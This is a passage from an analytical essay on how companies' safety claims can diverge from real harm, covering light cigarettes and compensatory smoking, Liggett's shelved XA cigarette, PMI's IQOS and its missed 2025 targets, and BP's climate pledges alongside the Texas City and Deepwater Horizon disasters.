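The calculation above assumes that light cigarettes are no more dangerous than regular ones, which may be too generous. The US Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that smokers' risk of lung cancer had risen over the decades in which companies were supposedly making cigarettes safer. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reports that the risk had doubled for men who smoked and increased tenfold for women. Part of the increase for women is probably because women in the earlier studies had typically smoked for fewer years.

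The mix of lung cancer types also changed. Squamous cell cancer, once the most common form in men, declined as fewer people smoked. Adenocarcinoma, which usually starts in the outer lung, did not decline and became more common than squamous cell cancer around 1990. Interaksyon, a Philippine news site, reported that researchers found adenocarcinoma rates have more than quadrupled in men and risen eightfold in women since the 1950s. One proposed explanation is that smokers who draw harder on a ventilated cigarette pull the smoke deeper into their lungs.

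The Surgeon General found the evidence sufficient to conclude that changes in cigarettes' design and composition since the 1950s had raised the risk of adenocarcinoma. The evidence was only "suggestive" that ventilated filters or higher levels of nitrosamines, a group of carcinogens in tobacco, were responsible. If ventilated filters did cause the extra cancers, light cigarettes were worse than the cigarettes they replaced, and switching smokers to them increased the harm even if none of those smokers would otherwise have quit.

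Researchers had also assumed that people smoked the redesigned cigarettes the same way they had smoked the old ones. According to AJMC, a medical journal's news service, scientists forecast lung cancer deaths wrongly for years, until they accounted for smokers' longer puffs.

### What the companies knew

An honest firm could have made the same mistake about the machine, but the US government argued that the tobacco companies had acted deliberately. In 1999 it sued nine manufacturers and two trade organizations under a racketeering law. In 2006, after a nine-month trial with 84 witnesses, the judge in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006) found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers "in most, but not all, of the areas alleged".

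According to extracts published by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Kessler found that the companies recognized internally that smokers chose lights for a perceived health benefit and used the claims about them as an excuse not to quit. She also found that the companies publicly denied that compensation was nearly complete and that the FTC's method was flawed, though they knew both were true. She counted the 1954 "Frank Statement" as part of the fraud because its promises were false. An appeals court upheld the core of the ruling in 2009.

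The companies therefore knew more than the public about the difference between what the test machines measured and what smokers inhaled, but they defended the tests anyway. Kessler could order remedies only against future violations. Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) reproduces her explanation that an earlier appeal ruling prevented her from taking the companies' past profits or making them pay for a large program to help smokers quit. But she banned terms such as "light", "low tar" and "mild", and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, years of appeals delayed the newspaper and television versions until 2017 and 2018.

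The federal government banned the words "light", "mild" and "low tar" from all cigarette packs and advertising in 2010, but this did not change the cigarettes. Almost all American brands still have vented filters, according to Roswell Park's *Marketed as a "Healthier" Choice, "Light" Cigarettes*. The European Union's ban also covered brand names, so Japan Tobacco could no longer use the name "Mild Seven" there, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *"Light" and "Low-Tar" Cigarettes* (2010).

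### Didn't health officials recommend low tar?

The companies' best defense is that they did what health officials asked. In the 1960s and 1970s, it was reasonable to expect filters and low-tar brands to reduce cancer, because tar contains carcinogens, and some early studies seemed to confirm this. A government agency designed the test for tar, and the Surgeon General's 1981 report advised smokers who would not or could not quit to switch to brands with lower yields. On this view, the companies should not be condemned for lowering a number that the government had told everyone to watch.

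Courts have disagreed about how much the FTC's role should count. In 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out a $10.1 billion judgment against Philip Morris over "light" labels because it found that the FTC had authorized such terms. Lawyers for the smokers later tried to revive the case, arguing that the FTC had never had a policy of permitting the terms. In their appeal of the racketeering case, the companies argued that Kessler's judgment conflicted with FTC policy and that the labels were not meant to defraud anyone, according to the trade publication CSP Daily News.

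The defense does hold for the decision to develop low-tar cigarettes. Many people outside the industry thought it was a good idea, so a company that acted on that belief in 1966 need not have been dishonest. The defense also suggests that officials share some of the blame for relying on the machine for so long.

The companies cannot use official endorsement of lower-yield cigarettes to defend what they said once they knew about compensation. The 1981 advice applied only if smokers did not smoke more, or differently, to make up for the lower yield. The companies had evidence that smokers were doing this, but they helped keep officials uninformed, so the officials could not correct their advice.

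### The safer cigarette that Liggett shelved

Liggett, a small tobacco company, may have developed a safer cigarette while the biggest companies sold ones that only seemed safer. From the 1950s, its scientists worked on a catalyst made of palladium and magnesium nitrate, which was meant to burn up dangerous compounds before they reached the smoker. SourceWatch's *Project XA*, a wiki entry, compares it to the palladium in spark plugs, which helps an engine burn gasoline more completely. Liggett stockpiled palladium for commercial production but abandoned the XA cigarette around 1979.

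James Mold, Liggett's assistant director of research, later testified that the company had feared lawsuits. SourceWatch's *James D. Mold* quotes him as saying that Liggett thought selling the cigarette "would seriously indict them for having sold other types of cigarettes." He said that lawyers attended every meeting on the project after 1975 and collected everyone's notes afterward. Liggett had planned to announce the work at a scientific conference in Buenos Aires. *Did Tobacco Firms Squelch 'Safe' Cigarette?*, a press story reposted by the Media Awareness Project, reports that Mold received a frantic call telling him to cancel the press conference.

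The same story describes a Liggett lawyer's rough notes, which show that he saw danger in both selling the XA and withholding it. Selling it could increase the company's liability for its existing products, but he also wrote "if withheld, conspiracy".

A made-up example shows why withholding the XA could still look cheaper. Suppose the XA would earn Liggett 20, and the company would lose 1,000 if courts held its older brands defective. If launching the XA raises the chance of that from 1 percent to 4 percent, the launch costs 30 in expected damages, so Liggett does better by shelving it. A new company with no older brands would earn the 20 without that added risk. A company with twice Liggett's past sales might face an expected cost of 60. Liability for past harm therefore discourages improvement most in the firms that have done the most harm, including the industry leader.

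Liggett's rivals shared the risk. Lawrence Meyer, a former Liggett lawyer, was expected to testify that other companies feared a safe cigarette "could result in infinite liability" because it would amount to admitting that all other cigarettes were unsafe, according to a summary described by the Los Angeles Times (1998). Mold recalled hearing in 1981 that a Philip Morris executive had threatened retribution if Liggett sold the XA. Nuclear operators also shared a risk, which gave the best of them a reason to bring the worst up to standard. If Meyer and Mold are right, the cigarette companies' shared risk instead gave them a reason to hold back the firm with the better product.

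Both men gave their accounts in litigation, and Meyer was testifying for a state that was suing the industry. The industry denied that it had neglected safer designs. Its lawyer David Bernick asked jurors in 1998 whether there was a "silver bullet" for cigarette design and said that nobody had told the companies of one. Cigarette makers also pointed out that they had gradually lowered tar and nicotine yields, the measure that had misled smokers. The government alleged in its racketeering suit that the companies had conspired not to market less hazardous cigarettes, but the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* that Kessler found this unproven. She also found Liggett not liable.

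So there is good evidence that fear of lawsuits influenced Liggett, and much weaker evidence of an industry-wide agreement. It is also unclear how much safer the XA was. Mold said it eliminated carcinogenic activity, but the tests were on animals, and smoking also causes heart disease and emphysema. Liggett forbade him to publish the research, so other scientists could not check it at the time.

Courts could reduce the conflict by refusing to treat a safer product as proof that the older ones were defective. But injured smokers would then lose some of their best evidence. A regulator could instead require every company to adopt a proven improvement, so that no firm would seem to admit fault by adopting it alone.

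### Choosing a measure that sellers cannot cheat

One way to test a safety metric is to ask how a company could most easily improve its score. Machines measured the tar in cigarettes, and the easiest way to lower the reading was to put a row of holes in the filter. DuPont's CFCs were measured in tons produced, and every ton not produced was a ton kept out of the atmosphere. Nuclear plants measured radiation doses on the workers themselves, so a plant could not improve its figures by assuming that workers stood farther from the reactor than they did.

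The equivalent for cigarettes would be to measure what smokers absorb, for example by testing their blood or urine for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. This would have revealed compensation within weeks, while the cancers took decades to appear. A cotinine test would not have detected the asbestos in Kent's filter or the extra nitrosamines, because it measures only nicotine intake. Anyone judging a new product, including the heated tobacco that PMI now sells, needs to test for hazards the old product did not have and to study how people use the new one.

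Outsiders also need to know what the seller's own researchers have found. The FTC did not withdraw its approval of the machine method for measuring tar and nicotine until 2008, decades after the companies learned that it did not reflect how their customers smoked.

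## Has Philip Morris International moved smokers off cigarettes?

In 2016 PMI committed to a "smoke-free" future, in which it would sell as few cigarettes as possible and build its business on other nicotine products. The main one is IQOS, a device launched in 2014 that heats tobacco without burning it. PMI had split in 2008 from Altria, whose American cigarette company helped mislead smokers about "light" cigarettes, so people had reason to be wary of another supposedly safer product from the same corporate family.

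PMI combines this promise with the inevitability argument that smokers would buy another brand if it stopped selling cigarettes. If so, it may be better that they buy from a company that is trying to sell them something else. PMI adds that cigarette profits have to pay for the change, and gives this as its reason for aiming to remain the leader in cigarettes in the meantime.

This claim of displacement is true only if IQOS is less harmful as people actually use it and replaces cigarettes they would otherwise have smoked.

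### What heating tobacco does and doesn't remove

An IQOS user pushes a short stick of processed tobacco into a holder, where an electric blade heats it to about 350°C. The stick lasts six minutes or 14 puffs, whichever comes first. Many of the poisons in cigarette smoke form when tobacco burns. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, accepts that IQOS doesn't burn tobacco, partly because the vapor contains similar levels of toxic chemicals whether or not oxygen is present.

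The FDA's most recent assessment, *Technical Project Lead Review of MRTPA(s)* (2026), reports that 107 of the 108 harmful or potentially harmful chemicals tested were lower in IQOS vapor than in cigarette smoke, or too low to measure. The reductions ranged from 47 to 99.9 percent per stick. Smokers adjust how they smoke to get their usual nicotine, which is why low-tar cigarettes did not make smoking safer, so a better comparison is the amount of each chemical per unit of nicotine. On that measure, the reductions were 20 to 99.8 percent.

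Researchers also measured the chemicals smokers absorbed. In four five-day trials, smokers who switched completely to IQOS reduced their exposure about as much as smokers who gave up tobacco. Exposure to the chemicals tested was also lower in longer trials, including one that followed Americans for a year, a reduction that light cigarettes would not have produced.

But a screening found 80 chemicals at higher levels in IQOS vapor than in smoke. PMI's later computer analysis identified 36 chemicals in the vapor that might damage DNA or cause cancer, up from 23 in the first review. PMI says the chemicals at higher levels make up only 0.15 percent of the particles in the vapor. The FDA is less sure, because only 10 of the 80 measurements are likely to be within a factor of five of the true amount.

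The evidence on disease is even thinner. Two six-month studies found that mice breathing IQOS vapor developed lung damage comparable to that from cigarette smoke, though both had serious methodological weaknesses. Heart research published since 2020 has also been less favorable than the animal studies PMI submitted. *Harm reduction associated with heated tobacco products* pooled six randomized trials with 1,362 participants and found that only three of 40 biological markers clearly improved in smokers who switched. Nobody has followed IQOS users long enough to measure their rates of cancer or heart disease.

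Someone who switches completely from cigarettes to IQOS therefore probably faces less danger, but how much less is unknown. Quitting tobacco is better. In an analysis that PMI submitted to the FDA, people who had quit had healthier levels of most markers than smokers, while people who mainly used IQOS differed little from smokers.

### What PMI may tell American smokers

In July 2020 the FDA allowed PMI to advertise IQOS with three statements: that it heats tobacco but does not burn it, that this significantly reduces the production of harmful chemicals, and that switching completely from cigarettes significantly reduces the body's exposure to them. American law distinguishes claims about reduced exposure from claims that a product reduces disease. To allow an exposure claim, the FDA must find that later studies are "reasonably likely" to show a substantial reduction in illness or death,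 and that allowing the claim should benefit the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco.

The 2020 orders ran for four years, during which PMI had to study how customers behaved. It had little chance to do so because it withdrew IQOS from the US in November 2021, after a trade tribunal barred imports of the product in a patent case. IQOS did not return until March 2025. PMI dropped a planned two-year study that would have followed IQOS users and a comparison group of smokers.

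On 17 April 2026 the FDA renewed PMI's modified risk orders for IQOS for another five years. Its letter, *Modified Risk Granted Orders*, forbids PMI to tell consumers that the FDA has "approved" IQOS, and requires new studies of how many smokers switch completely and how many use both products. The FDA can withdraw the orders if the marketing stops benefiting public health. Because IQOS sticks meet the legal definition of a cigarette, the FDA did not agree to PMI's request to drop three of the health warnings that cigarettes carry.

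The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids criticized the renewal in its *Comments to FDA on IQOS MRTP renewal* (2025), arguing that most IQOS users would not get the benefit the claim describes. The FDA's own evidence partly supports this, because the claim is about people who switch completely.

### Do IQOS buyers stop smoking?

PMI surveyed 439 regular American IQOS users in 2021. Nearly 92 percent had been smoking in the month before they tried it. By the time of the survey, about 11 months later on average, 51 percent were not smoking. Only 35 percent used IQOS and no other tobacco product. The FDA compared the share who had stopped smoking with the share in a study of all American smokers, in which about 7.5 percent said they had quit for six months or more during the past year.

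That comparison overstates IQOS's success, because PMI recruited people from its own customer database and almost all of them were still using the product. Suppose 1,000 smokers buy the device. Within months, 600 go back to cigarettes, while 400 keep using it and half of those stop smoking. A survey of current users would find that 50 percent had stopped, but only 20 percent of buyers would have. Smokers who buy an alternative may also be keener to quit than most.

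Another American survey, *Tobacco Use, Risk Perceptions, and Characteristics of Adults*, gave similar figures, with 49 percent of IQOS users still smoking. The FDA's 2020 review found that exclusive use ranged from 7.5 percent of users in American studies to 65 percent in Japan. Across 26 studies pooled in *Patterns of Use of Heated Tobacco Products*, 68 percent of people who used heated tobacco also smoked.

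These dual users may gain very little. In the year-long American trial, researchers found no statistically significant difference in exposure between people who used both products and people who only smoked. Most dual users in PMI's survey said they were smoking fewer cigarettes than before. For some this may be a step toward stopping, but a single survey can't show whether it is.

Heated tobacco might also lead people into smoking. *Patterns of Use of Heated Tobacco Products* found that non-smokers who used it had about six times the odds of taking up cigarettes. But this finding rests on two studies, and people drawn to one nicotine product may be more likely to try another anyway. PMI's US surveys found very little use among teenagers, which is to be expected because the product was off the market at the time.

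The best-known review of the subject is *Heated tobacco products for smoking cessation and reducing smoking prevalence* (Tattan-Birch, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2022). It searched for randomized trials of whether heated tobacco helps people quit, and called for more research on the question, funded independently of the industry.

### Was the 2025 target ambitious?

In June 2020 PMI set what it called "aspirational" targets for 2025, and it later added one for revenue. It missed all three.

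| Measure | Starting point | Target for 2025 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes shipped | 707 billion (2019) | Under 550 billion | 607.4 billion |
| Smoke-free units shipped | 60 billion (2019) | Over 250 billion | 179.1 billion |
| Smoke-free share of net revenue | Almost 32% (2022) | Over 50% | 41.5% |

The shipment figures come from Philip Morris International's report on its 2025 performance. The company's smoke-free shipments included 20.7 billion units of oral products, a business it expanded by buying Swedish Match in 2022.

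Missing the target might mean only that it was ambitious. Mehegan, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), based mainly at the University of Bath, tested this in *Analysis of Philip Morris International’s ‘aspirational’ target for its 2025 cigarette shipments* by projecting PMI's shipments forward at their existing rate of decline. They used quarterly figures from 2012, when PMI's cigarette shipments began to fall, to the end of 2019.

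They used three methods in case the answer depended on the choice. The first fitted a straight line to the figures, the second (ARIMA) predicted each quarter from earlier quarters, and the third (ETS) modeled the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. They then repeated the analysis with the figures from January 2020 to September 2023.

| Forecast of cigarette shipments in 2025 | Straight line | ARIMA | ETS |
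|---|---|---|---|
| From the trend before 2020 | 549.2 billion | 508.1 billion | 510.3 billion |
| From the trend after 2020 | 620.6 billion | 615.9 billion | 623.2 billion |

All three methods suggest that PMI could have met its target without doing anything new. The straight-line method meets it by less than a billion cigarettes, so the group's word "readily" fits the other two better. PMI's shipments fell by about 34 billion cigarettes a year between 2013 and 2020, faster than the roughly 26 billion a year needed to cut them from 707 to 550 billion over six years.

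But after a sharp drop in 2020, shipments stayed close to 620 billion a year. Shipments in 2025 were slightly below the group's projection, but still 10 percent above the target and 58 to 99 billion above the old trend. PMI made a little under two-thirds of the cut it had announced, most of it in the first year.

PMI launched IQOS in 2014, so the 2012–2019 trend used as the standard already includes any effect it had. PMI's cigarette sales fell by 3.7 percent a year between 2013 and 2020, compared with 2.6 percent for the world market outside China and 1.8 percent for British American Tobacco (BAT), its largest competitor. Some of that extra decline may have come from smokers switching to IQOS. The test therefore shows that the target required nothing beyond the existing trend, but it can't rule out that IQOS contributed to that trend.

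PMI's cigarette sales fell more slowly after 2020 even though IQOS sales kept growing, which is harder for PMI to explain if IQOS had been driving the decline. The wider market also slowed, with sales outside China falling by only 0.7 percent a year between 2020 and 2022, compared with 0.8 percent for PMI. But BAT's cigarette sales fell by 3 percent a year. Mehegan and colleagues caution that their figures for the wider market after 2020 cover only three years and come from Euromonitor, which has received money from PMI.

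PMI's 2025 results showed whether it had hit the target. Edwards and Hoek (2026) wrote in *PMI’s 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk ‘smoke-free world’ rhetoric* that the results called into question the company's claims to be transforming. Edwards was also one of the Bath group's authors, so this assessment is not independent of the group's, but anyone can check the shipment figures.

### A second business beside the first

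PMI tends to measure its progress by product use and sales. When it closed its 2025 plan, it reported 43.5 million adult users of its smoke-free products, sales in 106 markets, and $16.9 billion in smoke-free revenue. In 2017 it had expected at least 40 million of its customers to switch by 2025. The new figure is higher, but it counts people who use the products, and the surveys suggest that many of them still smoke.

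Revenue share has a similar problem, because it can rise without any fall in cigarette sales. A company that earns 100 from cigarettes can reach a smoke-free share of 41.5 percent by adding 71 from new products. Investors can still use the share to judge how far PMI depends on cigarettes and how costly it would be to give them up. Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International*, a profile by researchers at the University of Bath, puts combustibles at about 59 percent of PMI's 2025 revenue, and PMI's share of the cigarette market outside China at about 23 percent.

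According to its annual report, Philip Morris International increased its total shipments in 2025 for the fifth year in a row. The growth rates imply that it shipped about 9 billion fewer cigarettes than in 2024 and about 15 billion more heated sticks. If switching caused the whole fall in cigarettes, each extra heated stick replaced about 0.6 of a cigarette, and total harm fell only if a heated stick does less than 60 percent as much harm as a cigarette, which may well be true. But the company's cigarette sales were declining before heated tobacco became a large business, so some of the 9 billion drop would probably have happened without switching. In that case, heated sticks would have to be even less harmful for total harm to have fallen.

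PMI's cigarette figures do not capture smokers who switch to IQOS from another company's brand, such as one of BAT's. PMI estimates that cigarette sales in the international industry fell by 1.1 percent in 2025, and that a 10.2 percent rise in heated stick sales made up for most of the loss. This looks like displacement across the whole market, but it would be more convincing if cigarette sales had fallen faster than in earlier years, when heated tobacco was less common.

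The best evidence for PMI comes from Japan. Cochrane's *Do heated tobacco products help people to quit smoking*, a summary of the review by Tattan-Birch and colleagues, reports that cigarette sales there appeared to fall faster after heated tobacco arrived. Exclusive use of heated tobacco was also highest there. The reviewers were uncertain whether switching caused the change, since it is impossible to tell from sales figures who stopped buying cigarettes or why. Still, a faster decline is what we would expect if heated tobacco were replacing cigarettes, and it is hard to dismiss.

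Later sales in the region suggest this was difficult to repeat. PMI's cigarette sales in Asia-Pacific outside China fell about 5 percent a year between 2013 and 2020, but only 0.35 percent a year over the following two years. Its cigarette sales in the Middle East and Africa grew 3 percent a year between 2020 and 2022, more than twice as fast as the market, while BAT's fell.

### Does it matter who profits?

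Many smokers have tried to quit and failed. Advocates of harm reduction, the policy of making a dangerous habit safer for people who won't give it up, argue that these smokers are better off switching to a product that gives the same nicotine with much less poison, whoever sells it. Cigarette companies also have the shops, brands and customers. Forcing PMI to leave the industry would hand its smokers to rivals such as BAT, which earned only 15 percent of its revenue from products other than cigarettes in 2022, less than half PMI's share.

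On this view, critics who demand proof about cancer before accepting IQOS are asking smokers to wait decades while they keep using a product known to kill. Nicotine is addictive in either form, but smokers will switch only if IQOS satisfies them as much as cigarettes do. The FDA has reviewed the evidence twice and still expects IQOS to benefit the population.

Tobacco-control researchers mostly accept that IQOS exposes people to lower levels of harmful chemicals than cigarettes do. They object mainly to PMI's other conduct. Mehegan and colleagues note that since PMI announced its transformation, it has launched new cigarette brands, bought cigarette companies and opposed effective tobacco laws. The University of Bath's *Smoke and mirrors* describes how the large tobacco companies stress change to the public while telling investors that the cigarette business is strong. It also describes how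 they keep promoting cigarettes, especially in poorer countries and in places that ban the newer products.

Critics also suspect that harm reduction gives PMI influence. Edwards and Hoek point out that PMI set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which in 2018 launched an index to measure tobacco companies' transformation. The French campaign group Generation Without Tobacco argued in *IQOS* that the FDA's renewal was inconsistent with the international tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests.

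PMI could do more harm by lobbying than it does good by switching smokers to IQOS. In a country with 10 million smokers, for example, PMI might move 200,000 of them completely to IQOS but also help block a tax rise that would have led 3 percent, or 300,000, to quit tobacco altogether. That country would have been better off without PMI's involvement. If the tax would have failed even without PMI's lobbying, the harm-reduction advocates would be right about that country.

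The two sides could agree on every measurement of IQOS and still disagree about PMI. Someone can favor letting smokers buy heated tobacco without believing that the company selling it should have a say in tobacco laws.

### Telling transformation from addition

Under the Bath group's strict definition, a transforming tobacco company must make "substantial, rapid and verifiable progress" toward ending the production and sale of conventional tobacco within five years, everywhere it operates. PMI has clearly failed this test. But it never promised to meet it, and its critics wrote the definition, so it is fairer to ask whether PMI's cigarette sales are falling faster than they would have without IQOS.

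If heated tobacco displaces cigarettes, total cigarette sales across all companies should fall faster after its launch than they did before, and faster than in similar countries that ban it, after accounting for taxes and smoking laws. PMI could make this comparison easier by publishing its shipments of each product in each country.

Surveys should start with smokers before they buy IQOS and follow them for several years, alongside smokers who don't buy it. This would count the people who tried IQOS and went back to cigarettes, and show whether using both leads to quitting or becomes a settled habit. The study that PMI abandoned in the US would have followed people over time, but it would have started with established IQOS users. The FDA's new orders encourage a similar long-term study but also allow PMI to run repeated surveys that rely on people's memories.

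PMI's conduct toward cigarettes is also evidence. It could set a date to stop selling them in countries where IQOS is well established, or stop launching new brands. PMI can answer that its rivals would take the customers, and this inevitability argument has some force. It is a much weaker reason not to support higher cigarette taxes or a law ending cigarette sales, because these would apply to every company. DuPont backed a treaty against CFCs once it had something else to sell and could be sure that its competitors would have to stop too. PMI already has a substitute, so if it wanted cigarettes gone, it would have a commercial reason to ask governments for rules that favored the products it says will replace them. Continued opposition to such rules would be strong evidence that it expects to earn more from selling both.

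## Did BP's "Beyond Petroleum" make it a more responsible oil company?

PMI wanted to be judged by how many smokers it moved to a different product. BP made a more modest promise to take more care over the climate while selling more oil, which it expected to do for decades.

John Browne, BP's chief executive, set out this position at Stanford University in May 1997, when most oil companies were still questioning climate science. He argued that companies should act once the possibility of climate change "cannot be discounted", without waiting for proof. He said BP had reached that point, so unlike DuPont he could not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait.

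Browne committed BP to controlling its own emissions, funding research, joining projects such as forest conservation in Bolivia, developing alternative energy and contributing to the policy debate. Around the same time, BP left the Global Climate Coalition, the main American industry group opposing limits on emissions. In 2000 it adopted a sunburst logo and the slogan "Beyond Petroleum".

### A real cut in a small part of the problem

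In 1998 BP promised to bring its greenhouse gas emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010. The Environmental Defense Fund, BP's partner on the project, noted in *EDF Praises BP'S Commitment To Cutting Greenhouse Pollutants* that this was double the average cut industrialized countries had just agreed to in Kyoto. BP was also growing, so by its own account, published by the National Academies, the target meant emitting over 30 percent less in 2010 than it otherwise would have.

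BP planned to cut emissions partly through a trading scheme, which edie's *BP Amoco to launch group wide emissions trading scheme Jan 2000* described at its launch. Each part of the company received permits to emit a certain amount. A refinery that emitted less than its allowance could sell the spare permits to an oil field that emitted more, so the cuts would happen wherever they cost least.

Browne returned to Stanford in March 2002 to announce that BP had met the target almost eight years early and at no net cost, according to *BP Meets Targets 8 Years Early*, an article reposted on an internet forum. In *BP's emissions trading system*, Victor and House (2006) confirmed that emissions fell by more than 10 percent between 1998 and 2001. But their interviews with managers and traders showed that no money changed hands when units traded permits. The scheme mainly made managers aware of cuts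 that would save money.

The cuts were genuine, but they were weak evidence that BP was sincere. In an interview, *Former BP Head Reflects on His Call for Climate Action* (Murray 2022), Browne mentioned savings from capturing natural gas that BP would otherwise have wasted. A company that cared only about profit would have wanted the same savings once it had measured the waste.

The target also left out most of the emissions from producing and using BP's products. According to Browne's 1997 speech, BP's operations released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and customers released about 86 million more by using its products. Cutting the 9 million by a tenth reduces the total by about 1 percent. If BP's oil was as harmful as its rivals' before the cut, it was about 99 percent as harmful afterward. In the model where firms' harms add up, such a firm directly reduces the industry's total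 harm only if more than 99 percent of its sales replace its rivals' sales.

Browne uses the inevitability argument against people who want oil companies to stop producing, saying that OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, would supply the oil instead. Even if he is right, BP could do much good only by changing what other companies and governments did.

### Did other oil companies follow?

At first, hardly any other oil companies followed BP. Browne told Murray that most of his peers found the speech "eminently ignorable" and that the industry's trade associations kept lobbying. Shell left the Global Climate Coalition in 1998 and several other large members followed, which suggests that BP had made it easier for a big company to leave. But the Kyoto agreement had also made membership more embarrassing. The coalition had campaigned against Kyoto, and by the time it closed in 2002, the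 Bush administration had rejected the agreement.

BP had neither a treaty that bound its competitors nor a substitute ready to sell, both of which had given DuPont its influence. Browne said in 1997 that solar power cost about twice as much as conventional electricity at times of peak demand. He also preferred market-based policies to "regulation alone", though such policies could include binding limits on emissions. Asked in 2022 whether he would have welcomed more regulation at the time, he said, "Yes, probably". He explained that one company can achieve only so much, and that a board that goes far beyond the law may be accused of neglecting its shareholders.

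### What BP spent its money on

Two years after the rebrand, Browne told an audience in Houston that the deepwater Gulf of Mexico would be the "central element" of BP's growth. *BP CEO Browne* (Poruban, 2002) reports that BP held a third of the reserves discovered there and planned to spend close to $15 billion on the area over the next decade. In 2005 BP announced that it would spend up to $8 billion over ten years on alternative energy, a category that included some gas-fired power stations. BP therefore planned to spend nearly twice as much on one oil region as on alternative energy worldwide.

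The gap between "Beyond Petroleum" and BP's spending was still wide in 2020, two decades after it adopted the slogan. Its low-carbon investment was roughly $500 million a year, which it said it would raise tenfold, to about $5 billion a year, by 2030.

Browne had never hidden that BP would develop alternatives in addition to oil and gas. Investors who read his speeches knew this, but drivers who saw "Beyond Petroleum" at a filling station could easily have thought the company was leaving the oil business.

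### Counting injuries and preventing explosions

An oil company has to protect its workers from two kinds of accident. The common kind includes falls, cuts and crushed fingers, and companies usually track it by counting injuries. The other kind happens when flammable or toxic material burns, explodes or escapes from pipes, tanks or wells, and preventing it is called process safety.

A bakery with a gas oven has to prevent both burns and gas explosions. Better gloves can reduce burns, but they do nothing about a corroded gas pipe. The pipe may leak for years without hurting anybody, so the injury record can look excellent until the building blows up. To judge process safety, the bakery would have to count small leaks, overdue inspections and alarms that don't work.

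On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The excess ran into an old drum that vented to the open air, and the vapor exploded. The Independent's *Image and reality* (2007) reports that the blast killed 15 people and injured more than 170, the worst industrial accident in America in a decade. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP had known about safety lapses at the refinery years before the explosion but had still cut maintenance spending.

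BP then commissioned former secretary of state James Baker to lead a review of its American refineries. The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that BP had not provided enough resources for safety and that top managers had missed concerns raised by lower-level employees. It also found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good process safety. BP had been measuring injuries and carbon emissions, and both fell, in line with Browne's saying that "what gets measured gets managed".

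BP inherited some of Texas City's problems. Lustgarten, a reporter for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, acknowledged in written questions to BP in 2010 that the refinery was known to be in bad shape before BP acquired it in the Amoco merger. But BP had run it for more than six years by the time of the explosion, and according to Lustgarten, the drum had been due for replacement for years.

The same weakness appeared in Alaska, where a corroded pipeline at BP's Prudhoe Bay field caused a large oil spill in 2006. According to Lustgarten's questions, a BP executive told Congress he had not known about the cost pressures on the corrosion-control program. BP's Alaskan workers had raised concerns about maintenance in a 2001 company review, and in a 2007 BP survey they reported no significant change. Most felt that BP was not looking out for their safety, despite its attention to "slips, trips,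 and falls".

Tony Hayward replaced Browne in 2007 and promised to "focus like a laser on safety". Before taking over, he had warned that BP's culture of doing more with less "needs to be deployed with great judgement and wisdom". BP did not directly answer Lustgarten's questions about how his safety promise fit with its decision to cut more than 4,000 jobs, and why it had moved Alaska's safety and environment team to a lower level of management.

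On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. Senior BP managers had been visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

*CEO speeches and safety culture* (Amernic and Craig, 2017) closely analyzes the speech Hayward gave to BP's shareholders five days before the explosion. It treats a chief executive's language as central to how a large company thinks about safety. This is plausible, but a speech is much weaker evidence than a maintenance budget or the Alaskan surveys, because it shows what a leader chose to emphasize and not what happened on the rig.

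BP was not solely to blame. Fortune's *BP's settlement saga by the numbers* (2014) reports that a federal judge assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean, which owned the rig, and 3 percent to Halliburton, a contractor. It is also hard to say exactly how much worse BP was than its peers. The Independent called its safety record the worst of all the oil majors. Lustgarten wrote that BP had more spills and safety violations than its competitors in the United States, even after adjusting for the size of its operations. Neither piece gave the underlying figures, but BP's two fatal disasters and a major spill in just over five years also suggest that it was less safe than its peers.

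### Did the climate campaign distract BP from safety?

Bradley (2025), who writes for a free-market energy blog, argues in *Deepwater Horizon at 15* that the two halves of this record are connected because Browne spent time and money on climate change that should have gone to safety. According to Bradley, BP saved about $5 million on a well that cost more than $100 million, and the blowout cost it over $60 billion.

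The campaign may have distracted managers from the refineries. But by BP's account, the emission cuts paid for themselves, so they didn't take money from maintenance. Official investigators blamed the Texas City explosion on cost-cutting, which a company with no interest in the climate could also have done.

The two goals probably fared differently because capturing waste gas brought in money that managers could count within a year, while good maintenance costs money every year and its benefit is an explosion that doesn't happen. The Energy Year's *BP in $1.7 bln Deepwater Horizon charge* cites a Reuters estimate that the spill cost BP about $65 billion. At that cost, saving $5 million loses money on average if it raises the chance of a blowout by more than 1 in 13,000. Nobody on a rig can see a difference that small, so a crew could take the cheaper option on hundreds of wells and conclude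 from experience that it was safe.

This is why a firm's care about one hazard is weak evidence of its care about another. BP's climate record showed that it would reduce a danger when doing so was cheap and visible. An outsider needed separate evidence, such as inspection backlogs and leaks, to judge whether its wells were safe.

After the spill, BP's next chief executive, Robert Dudley, created a safety division that reported directly to him and had the power to intervene in any of the company's technical work. This was a better remedy than another promise because the people with that power were not the managers responsible for costs. Dudley also said he did not believe BP had a safety problem.

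### The bigger promise of 2020

In February 2020 a new chief executive, Bernard Looney, announced that BP aimed to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Later that year he said BP would cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030. The output cut was far more ambitious than Browne's target because it limited production itself, not just the emissions from production.

A company can meet an output target by selling an oil field to a buyer that keeps pumping, which lowers the company's own figures without reducing total emissions. Still, selling less oil means giving up income, so BP's promise to cut output was a more costly signal than anything it had done under Browne.

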